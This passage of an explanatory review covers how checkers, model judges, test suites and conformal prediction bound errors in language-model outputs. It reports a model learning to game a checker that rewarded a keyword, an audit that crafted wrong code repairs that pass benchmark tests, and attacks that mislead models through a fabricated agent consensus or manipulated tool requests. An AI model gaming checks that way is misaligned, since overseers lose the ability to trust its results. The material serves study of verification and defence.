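| 20 | 64.5% | 30.6% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 67.8% | 32.1% | 0.1% |

The first answer the checker accepts has odds of 95 to 45 of being right, no matter which attempt produced it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same limit applies if the system makes all its attempts first and then picks an accepted answer at random.

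Reducing f from 0.05 to 0.01 would raise the 68 per cent to 91 per cent, while increasing t to 1 would raise it only to 69 per cent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a checker's overall accuracy can hide a high f. For example, if a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a checker that accepts everything is 95 per cent accurate even though its f is 1.

Rejecting right answers matters more when there is no second attempt. In one of Iyengar's tests, a software agent fixed 32.5 per cent of reported bugs without a checker, but only 25.1 per cent when a model checked its single attempt.

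### Repeating the judgment

A language model used as a checker is often called a judge. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, January 2026) derives guarantees for repeating both the question and the judgment. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance that N attempts are all wrong is (1 − p)^N. If the judge accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the chance that it accepts none of the N answers is (1 − pt − (1 − p)f)^N. To lower the false acceptance rate, the system asks the judge about each accepted answer K more times and takes a majority vote. If t is above one half and f is below it, the vote's error rates fall exponentially as K grows.

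The experiments used simple tasks, such as finding the seventh word of a sentence, which a small model got right 33 per cent of the time. If the checker accepts 75 per cent of right answers (t = 0.75) and 25 per cent of wrong ones (f = 0.25), the formula gives an error rate among accepted answers of 40 per cent after one judgment and 0.8 per cent after a majority vote of 17 more. The experimental results matched the theory.

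But the judge in these experiments was a program that flipped the correct verdict at random a quarter of the time. Its errors were independent by design, so the match confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about real judges.

The guarantees require the attempts to be independent, which is realistic for repeated samples on one fixed question. They also require the judge's verdicts to be independent, both across different answers and across repeated checks of the same answer, which is much less realistic. If the judge had the same error rates but always gave the same verdict on the same answer, all 17 votes would repeat the first verdict, and 40 per cent of accepted answers would still be wrong.

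Voting can even make accepted answers less reliable. Iyengar gives an example in which 60 per cent of wrong answers pass each judgment with probability 0.75, and the rest with probability 0.05. A single judgment accepts 47 per cent of wrong answers, but a large vote accepts about 60 per cent, because it passes nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second. Suppose the judge always accepts 90 per cent of right answers and always rejects the other 10 per cent. If p, the share of all answers that are right, is 0.4, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56 to 50 per cent. In general, extra votes lower this share if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

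Taking more votes from real judges can either raise or lower the acceptance of wrong answers. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight model judges, picking a judge at random for each vote. On competition mathematics, a third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one vote to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, and final accuracy hardly changed. On graduate science questions, nine votes cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter. This raised final accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

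### Programs that pass their tests and fail the task

Rerunning tests repeats their mistakes, because they check the same inputs each time. One problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model called CodeGen-6B wrote one that picks out the positive numbers but cuts off their decimals. Given 0.5, −2 and 3.7, the function returns 0 and 3. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

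In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its program passed the tests, as many researchers hoped at the time. They let models retry against the original tests, then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set. For many weak models, the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, and no number of retries could close that gap.

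Retries can also make accepted answers less reliable when some tasks are harder than others. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B's results with a simple model in which 58 per cent of tasks are easy and 42 per cent are hard. Each program Llama writes has a 0.87 probability of being right on an easy task and 0.13 on a hard one. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 84 per cent of the programs accepted on the first attempt are right.

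After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42 to 83 per cent, and on hard tasks only 37 per cent of accepted programs are right. If the system keeps trying until it has an accepted program for every task, only 72 per cent of those programs are right.

Whether to try again therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the first attempt is worthwhile in this model, but the second does more harm than good on average. In the experiments, the best number of attempts at that ratio was five or fewer for all four models tested.

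Test suites for larger programs have gaps too. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11 per cent of the repairs that passed the benchmark's tests were wrong, which inflated the scores of repair tools by 6.4 percentage points on average. Of 22 wrong repairs found by a closer comparison, 11 would still have passed if all the developers' tests had been run.

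Adding tests helps, but the new tests can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a study of programs that passed a benchmark's original tests but failed an extended set. Only about half of those programs were actually wrong. In another study, 62 per cent of the tests that a model wrote to close gaps in existing tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

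### Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch

A checker's false acceptance rate also depends on which model made the mistakes. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a larger share of weak models' accepted programs were wrong, because that share also depends on p. If the weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and the strong one 90 per cent, the formula implies that 88 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs are right and 97 per cent of the strong model's, assuming that the tests accept every right program. The strong model's share is higher because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each one is more likely to pass.

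Model judges have the same weakness. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong ones more often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

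Anyone who replaces a model with a better one should measure the checker's error rates again, because the old rates were measured on mistakes that the new model may no longer make.

### Lenient and strict judges

The next table applies the formula to published error rates. Rows 1, 2 and 4 use figures from Gupta and Joshi, and row 3 uses Iyengar's. The last two columns give the share of accepted answers that would be right.

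| Checker of mathematics answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an answer key | 89.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A language model | 83.8% | 33.6% | 22% | 71% |
| One of eight model judges, at random | 93.1% | 50.7% | 17% | 65% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 77% | 97% |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects almost four in ten right answers, but the answers it accepts are much more reliable than those accepted by the two lenient judges. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favor, because the wrong answers it was tested on were deliberately corrupted and may have been easier to spot. The fixed rules do best, but they need an answer key, so they are useful for training and testing models but not for questions whose answers nobody knows.

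The zero in the first row is also uncertain. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports no false acceptances in 400 cases for a similar rule-based checker, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.75 per cent. If p is 0.1 and t is 0.9, that rate would make about 7 per cent of accepted answers wrong.

Most model judges seem to err on the lenient side. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60 to 65 per cent of their errors by accepting wrong answers. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 disputed verdicts on mathematical proofs and found that its judge had wrongly accepted ten proofs and wrongly rejected three. Most of the ten it wrongly accepted left out an important step or were otherwise incomplete.

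*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) used two models to judge whether new claims were true. The models erred mostly by rejecting true ones. They rejected most genuine updates to known facts, even when the prompt included a source and stated that it was correct.

### Searching harder can find the checker's mistakes

With the first checker in this section, only 2 per cent of accepted answers are right if p is 0.001 instead of 0.1. A system that keeps trying until an answer is accepted will still return something, but it will almost always be a wrong answer that the checker failed to reject. The checker rejects programs that crash or give absurd results, so the wrong programs that remain are those with bugs the tests don't cover.

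Deliberately searching for these gaps finds more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which a program tried to write wrong repairs that would pass SWE-bench's tests. It succeeded on 18.4 per cent of the sampled tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5 per cent when it could keep revising.

When training rewards a model for answers that a checker accepts, random errors in the checker often do little harm, because the model can't learn to cause them. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, and the model still reached 72 per cent accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent with correct rewards. However, another model's training collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed. When researchers instead made a checker accept any answer containing a particular word, the model learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6 per cent instead of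 85.6 per cent.

### Can a model correct its own answers?

A system can also use the model as its own checker by asking it to review and correct its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models with no outside feedback in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. In one task, the model had to assign "true" or "false" to variables so that a logical formula held. Solutions to this task are hard to find but easy to check. Another task used multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of all questions on which the review changed the result.

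| Model | Logic: corrected | Logic: spoiled | BBEH: corrected | BBEH: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

On the logic task, the models could test each part of the formula, and they rarely changed a right answer. On BBEH, the review made two of the five models slightly less accurate. Even where the review helped, some corrections may have been lucky, since a model that replaces a wrong option with a random one will sometimes pick the right one.

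It isn't clear whether stronger models are better at correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors, because stronger models' errors were deeper. The figures from Stav and colleagues don't fit that pattern. Gemini 3 Pro corrected all of its errors on the logic task and a quarter of those on BBEH, while Mistral Large corrected about half on the logic task and 12 per cent on BBEH.

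*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction improved models' output more steadily when the models could consult external sources than when they only reviewed their own work.

### When imperfect checkers help

A checker with a fairly high error rate can still be worth using. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B on 181 moderately easy mathematics problems. Filtering narrowed the gap in accuracy from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The smaller model gained more because its mistakes were easier to detect.

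Combining different checkers can help more than repeating one. If two checkers each have t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, their errors are independent, and both must accept an answer, then 98 per cent of accepted answers are right at p = 0.1, compared with 68 per cent for one checker. Real checkers share too many errors to do that well, but Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak checkers, achieved part of this gain. In Iyengar's comparison on competition mathematics, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86 to 93 per cent of the time, against about 81 per cent when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On graduate science questions it was right only about 43 per cent of the time, which was worse than a single judgment. A developer would therefore have to test such a combination on the intended task before relying on it.

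Checking individual steps can also find mistakes that a judge misses when it reads a whole solution. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had groups of small models solve the same problem, then located the steps where their reasoning diverged. A judge trained for the purpose compared the arguments at each of these steps. On average, this method was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote, while a judge that read the complete solutions did no better than the vote. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, the method found the right answer 65 per cent of the time.

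*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out a condition under which a series of checks can provide a guarantee. Suppose a false claim has at most a 30 per cent chance of passing each check, whatever the results of the earlier ones. Its chance of passing four in a row is then at most 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. Each check must be able to expose a false claim that has passed the others, though the checks don't have to be fully independent. Asking the same judge the same question four times usually fails this condition, because a false claim that has passed once may be almost certain to pass again.

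## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a single answer?

A system can ask the model how confident it is and use only the high-confidence answers, instead of relying on a separate judge. This works only if answers given with higher confidence are more likely to be correct.

### Why a stated 90 per cent is no guarantee

A model's confidence is itself an output, and it can be badly calibrated. In a test described in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 per cent or more. Its average confidence in those answers was 98.5 per cent, but only 83 per cent of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same test. Models can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found this for Claude Opus 4.6 on all four question types it tested.

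A developer could correct the reported confidence by reading "98 per cent" as "83 per cent". But 83 per cent is still an average over the questions in that test, and it doesn't show which 17 per cent of the answers are wrong. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing between answers.

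Confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones only if the right ones tend to score higher, which can happen even when the scores themselves are inaccurate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. It then tried the 87 that passed an audit. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the model had given the settled one the higher chance about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random numbers.

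### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence only to rank answers, and works out from cases with known answers how far down the ranking to go. It returns a set of answers instead of one. The aim is a chosen coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the correct answer. The textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begins with the simplest version, split conformal prediction:

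1. Set aside n cases that played no part in training the model and whose correct answers are known. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score for how badly its correct answer fits the model's output. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
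4. For a new question, score every possible answer in the same way, and output all those that score at or below the threshold.

With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system outputs every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. With 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, it contains only the first. With 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, it contains all four, so the user learns only that the model is uncertain.

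The method also works when the answer is a number. The score can then be the distance between the prediction and the true value, and the output is the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

### Why the coverage is at least 90 per cent

The proof assumes only that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

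The 999 calibration scores and the still unknown score of the new question's correct answer make 1,000 scores in total. Because the 1,000 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 if there are no ties. The set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the 900th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score's rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. In general, this probability is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is never less than 1 − α, and ties can only increase it.

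This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is. Even random scores would give valid sets, but each wrong option would also be included 90 per cent of the time, so a set would contain 3.6 of four options on average. The proof for Freivalds' test also holds for any producer of answers, but the checker generates the randomness in that test, whereas conformal prediction relies on randomness in how cases arrive, which the developer usually can't control.

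The 90 per cent is also an average over the choice of calibration cases. With 999 cases, the threshold calculated from one particular set will usually give a true coverage between 88 and 92 per cent. With 49, the range is roughly 82 to 98 per cent. With fewer than nine, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of calibration scores, so the only valid output is every possible answer.

### Coverage is an average over cases

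The proof guarantees 90 per cent coverage on average over all the questions that might arrive, but coverage can vary between them. A system with 95 per cent coverage on the easy four fifths of its questions and 70 per cent on the hard fifth has overall coverage of 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent, even though anyone who asks a hard question gets only 70 per cent coverage.

The guarantee does not apply separately to sets of a particular size. Suppose half of a system's sets contain one answer, and 82 per cent of these answers are right, while 98 per cent of the larger sets contain the right answer. Overall coverage is 90 per cent, but a user who acts whenever the set has just one answer will be wrong in 18 per cent of those cases.

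*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The predictions could have 95 per cent coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for everyone else. A patient would presumably prefer conditional coverage, which means that the predictions are right 95 per cent of the time for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

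Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee how often it will be right for patients with one exact set of measurements. If some of the measurements are continuous, the calibration data will almost never include another patient with exactly the same values, so nothing rules out that the drug works quite differently for those values. A method that has to keep the guarantee in every such case must return intervals that are infinitely long on average. Barber and colleagues credit the proof to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman.

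Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95 per cent coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients. One crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Misses then affect at most 0.5 per cent of all patients, so even if they all fall in one such subgroup, they affect at most 5 per cent of it. The resulting intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no other method does essentially better. The requirement is demanding because it applies to every subgroup of that size, including ones nobody would think to define.

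Guarantees for subgroups chosen in advance are much easier to obtain. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run the procedure separately for each, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. In the earlier example, the hard questions would get a more lenient threshold and larger sets, and both groups would have 90 per cent coverage. But each group needs enough calibration cases of its own. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the idea to groups that overlap, such as women and people over 60. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also allows groups that depend on the correct answer, and proves that the error in a group's coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of cases per group, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

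### When the questions change

Suppose the mix of questions changes after calibration, so that hard ones make up three fifths instead of one fifth. The same thresholds now give 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 per cent coverage. The new questions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration questions, so the proof doesn't apply.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of questions changes but each kind of question still has the same answers. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how to restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration case. The weight is the share of questions of that kind now, divided by their share in the calibration data. Here a hard case gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and an easy one 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The threshold is then the score below which 90 per cent of the total weight lies, where the total includes the new case's weight.

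With weighting, a few heavily weighted cases determine most of the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 800 easy and 200 hard cases, this is 1,000²/2,000 = 500, so weighting in effect halves the data. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that actual coverage then varies more around its target. Weighting also requires a good estimate of how the mix has changed. It can't help with a kind of question that was absent from the calibration data, or when the correct answers change, for example because a new law has come into force.

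### When the model's scores change

With language models, coverage can fall even though the questions stay the same. All the tests in this table had a target of 90 per cent:

| What changed after calibration | Coverage before | Average coverage after |
|---|---|---|
| Different sets of questions about images | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| Model settings, on common-sense questions | 91.2% | 82.7% |
| Other "agents" gave the model a wrong answer | 90.0% | 73.9% |
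| Model settings, on harder exam questions | 90.2% | 63.9% |

The first row comes from *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025), which calibrated models on one set of image questions and tested them on another. Coverage mostly stayed at its target, partly because many of the prediction sets were larger than necessary, but it fell to 83 per cent for some combinations.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained model fixed. They changed only the temperature and the precision of the stored weights, which companies often adjust to save memory or speed up a service. The second and fourth rows give averages over eight small models. With the least suitable calibration settings, coverage on the exam questions was 51 per cent.

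Temperature can do this. In the earlier example, three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the second option is correct. Its probability is 0.31 at a temperature of 2 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.5. If calibration at the higher temperature produced a rule to keep every option with a probability above 0.25, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would remove the correct answer from the set.

Weighting can't fix this, because the questions are as common as before, so every weight is 1. Doula and Mühlhäuser instead calibrated separately under each setting the system might use and applied the most lenient of the resulting thresholds. This restored the target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. Recalibrating whenever a setting changes is simpler, but the developer has to know that it has changed.

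Someone else can also cause the shift. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models on questions they answered alone, then showed them an invented conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. The third row of the table gives the average result. The result was worse for questions on which the models had been unsure but the set had still usually included the right answer, where coverage fell from 87 to 47 per cent. In another test, an attacker who targeted only the least confident tenth of questions cut coverage on them from 92 to 52 per cent, while overall coverage fell from 90 to 86 per cent. An operator who monitors only the average could easily miss the larger drop.

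### Removing doubtful claims

A system can't list every possible answer to "Tell me about this person", so conformal prediction needs a different form for longer text. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove the least certain claims from the model's answer until the remaining claims are probably all true.

1. For each calibration question, the model writes an answer, and a second prompt splits it into separate claims.
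2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The best method generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many of them contained the claim.
3. People check every claim. The answer's own score is the lowest cut-off above which all its claims are true, at that cut-off and at every stricter one.
4. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these cut-offs, as before.
5. For a new question, the system removes all the claims below the threshold and joins the rest into a text.

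Suppose a calibration answer has four claims, which appear in 5, 4, 2 and 1 of the other samples, and the claim with a count of 2 is false. The cut-off has to be just above 2 to remove it, which also removes the claim with a count of 1, whether or not that claim is true. The ranking argument then shows that, after this filtering, a new answer has at least a 1 − α chance of containing no false claims.

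In one published example, GPT-4 wrote a short biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. The filter removed claims about his birth date, birthplace and award nominations, but kept those about his career at *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80 per cent but removed around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the gain was similar and filtering removed a tenth of the claims. The rates of fully correct answers matched their targets closely on average, but with so few questions they varied by about 9 points from one random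 split to another.

An answer can be incomplete even when every claim left after filtering is true. In one example, GPT-4 calculated i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1, and got 3i because it took i⁻²⁵ to be i instead of −i. The filtered version keeps the correct steps for i⁵ and i⁴⁵ but doesn't give the sum. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true, so the filter can't keep a step after removing what it relies on.

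An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave several open models reference texts to work from, filtered the answers, and counted how many still contained anything. When the target was high, many were empty or contained too little to answer the question.

The guarantee also failed when the test answers differed from the calibration data. With calibration claims written by GPT-4 and test answers from a smaller model, the share of fully correct answers fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It fell sharply when the researchers replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data raised the share again but left far more answers empty, because the scores didn't separate the invented claims from true ones. A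 small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, labeled the claims as true or false in these tests. The researchers compared its labels with human ones, but a guarantee based on such labels is still partly about which claims gpt-5-nano labels as true.

### Controlling other kinds of error

Coverage treats every miss alike. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) generalises it to any loss with a known maximum B, as long as the loss never rises when the system becomes more cautious. An example is the share of a contract's relevant clauses that a search fails to find, which can only fall as the search returns more text. The system uses the least cautious setting λ for which

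(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. Adding B treats the new case as if it had the worst possible loss. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. If a miss has a loss of 1 and anything else has a loss of 0, then with n = 999 and α = 0.1 the rule allows 99 misses among the calibration cases. The 900th smallest score leaves exactly 99 above it, so this is split conformal prediction again.

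Some natural measures don't fall steadily. For example, the share of false claims in a filtered text rises when the filter removes a true one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the system chooses from a finite number of settings, m. The average loss may then exceed the target by on the order of √(log m / n), where n is the number of calibration cases, so a developer with few cases has to leave a margin.

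### Answering only when the error rate is low enough

A system that may abstain can use risk control with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. At α = 0.1, it gives a wrong answer to at most 10 per cent of all questions. Because that total includes abstentions, a system that answers only a fifth of its questions and gets half of those wrong still meets the target.

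Users usually care about the error rate among the answers they receive. Ordinary conformal methods don't bound this rate, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out. One solution is to count errors among the accepted calibration answers and allow for sampling error. Suppose the system accepts 300 calibration answers at some confidence threshold, and 15 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5 per cent, but a standard calculation gives an upper limit of about 7.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates this limit for each threshold, then uses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the limit below the target. The guarantee then holds with high probability over the choice of calibration cases, which is stronger than holding only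 on average over them.

If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions, the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them to reduce the error rate among answered questions to α, according to a result that Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) cite in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*. A system reaches this minimum only if it abstains solely on questions it would have got wrong. With μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the minimum is 22 per cent.

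Real systems pay more, because their confidence ranks answers imperfectly. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured the error rate of a Qwen model when it answered only the questions on which it was most confident:

| Share of questions answered | Wrong answers, English | Wrong answers, Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 57.0% |
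| 80% | 38.6% | 53.7% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 49.3% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 44.3% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 35.4% |

A perfect system would need to abstain on 38 per cent of the English questions to get its error rate below 10 per cent, but this one had to abstain on about 80 per cent. In Arabic, even the most confident fifth of its answers were wrong more than a third of the time, so a developer who asked for a 10 per cent error rate would probably get a system that almost never answers. The two tests used different questions, so language may not explain the whole difference between the English and Arabic results.

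Better measures of confidence improve the results. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a model's internal activity how much relevant knowledge went into an answer. The method has guarantees for both how often the system answers and how often it is right. In the experiments, 75 per cent of the answers it gave were correct, an improvement that still leaves one in four wrong.

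### When the calibration labels are wrong

In all these methods, the labels on the calibration cases determine what counts as an error. Liu and colleagues examined systems that translate a question into a database query. A common way to label such a query is to run it on a sample database and compare the result with that of a reference query. This can label a wrong query as correct, because two queries with different meanings can return the same table by chance.

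They calibrated abstention on these labels so that the system would give wrong answers to at most 10 per cent of questions. Two database experts judged the answers and found that one model answered 20.0 per cent of questions wrongly and another 17.2 per cent. The experts also disagreed with a stricter test, which runs each query on many databases. The experts rejected 15 to 18 per cent of the answers the test accepted, and only about 36 per cent of those it rejected. Some of the reference queries were defective.

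Random label errors can make a system abstain too often. *IntroConformal* (2026) calibrated a filter for image descriptions, then reversed some of the labels at random. With 15 per cent reversed, the risk of a false claim fell from 5.4 per cent to below 0.1 per cent, but the system abstained 77 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. Most of the answers were correct, so the reversals mainly marked correct answers as wrong, which made the procedure more cautious. Lenient labels make it less cautious, and this effect can't be detected from the calibration data.

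### Guarantees over several turns

Many systems now search for information, read the results and decide whether to search again. Suppose such a system builds a set of answers after each of three rounds, and each set misses the right answer 10 per cent of the time. If the system chooses when to stop based on the results, and the misses fall on different questions, its final set could miss the right answer up to 30 per cent of the time. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to debates between models, therefore claims its guarantee only for a round fixed in advance.

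A system can stop early and keep a guarantee if it divides the permitted error among the rounds. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, using three models, five sets of questions and coverage targets from 75 to 95 per cent. Coverage met or exceeded the target in nearly every case. In the best case, the system needed an average of 1.8 rounds instead of three.

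The sets varied widely in usefulness. GPT-4o-mini's sets contained about two answers on average for trivia questions, while Qwen3.5-9B's contained 43 for questions that required several facts. The sets could also include "can't answer", which counted as correct when none of the sampled answers was right. Without such an option, the coverage target may be impossible to meet. If no sampled answer is right for 15 per cent of questions, sets drawn from the samples cannot reach 90 per cent coverage. Voting has the same limit, because it cannot recover an answer that none of the models gave. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore first estimates the lowest achievable error rate and offers a guarantee only above it.

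Reliability is even harder to guarantee for agents that take actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual methods assume one input, one output and one label for whether the output was correct. An agent's steps depend on one another, and recalibrating each step separately ignores this. Abstaining partway through a task also has different consequences. If an agent stops after sending half of a company's payments, someone has to work out which ones were sent.

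## Can a network's behaviour be proved for every input in a region?

Conformal prediction limits misses to a chosen share, on average over randomly drawn cases. An attacker who can choose the input can search for the misses and use only those. Protecting against such an attacker requires a guarantee for every input in some region.

### Forged messages and misled classifiers

Checksums have the same weakness. A CRC detects almost all random damage, but it always accepts a forged message whose checksum was computed correctly. In the earlier example, the sender transmits the data 1101 as 1101001. A forger who wants to replace the data with 0101 can do the same division, get the remainder 100 and send 0101100, which passes the check.

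Cryptography solves this with a secret key. In a common method called HMAC, the sender and receiver share the key, and the sender attaches a tag, which is a hash of the key and the message. A forger without the key can only guess the tag, and a guess at a 256-bit tag succeeds with probability 2^-256. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) uses such tags to protect the requests that AI agents send to outside tools, and they add less than 0.1 milliseconds per request.

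A tag is a reference value that the sender can compute from the right message, but nobody has computed one from the right label of a new photograph. A camera could sign its pictures to prove that nobody altered them later, but an attacker can put a sticker on a road sign before the camera takes the picture. A misled agent can also send a correctly signed request for the wrong action. Maloyan combined signatures with isolation and other defences, and the combination cut the average success rate of attacks from 53.7 to 12.4 per cent across 847 scenarios.

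An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to cause a wrong answer. The change can be too small for people to notice and still mislead an accurate classifier, because many tiny effects add up. Suppose a classifier chooses between "stop sign" and "speed limit" using a weighted sum of an image's 150,528 colour values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. The values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. If an attacker moves every value by one step in whichever direction favours the wrong answer, the sum changes by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If the steps go up and down at random, their effects mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by only 0.015. Good results on randomly damaged images are therefore weak evidence that a classifier can withstand deliberate changes.

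Training a network on adversarial examples often helps, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many such defences. A failed attack doesn't prove that other attacks will fail too.

### Bounding a small network

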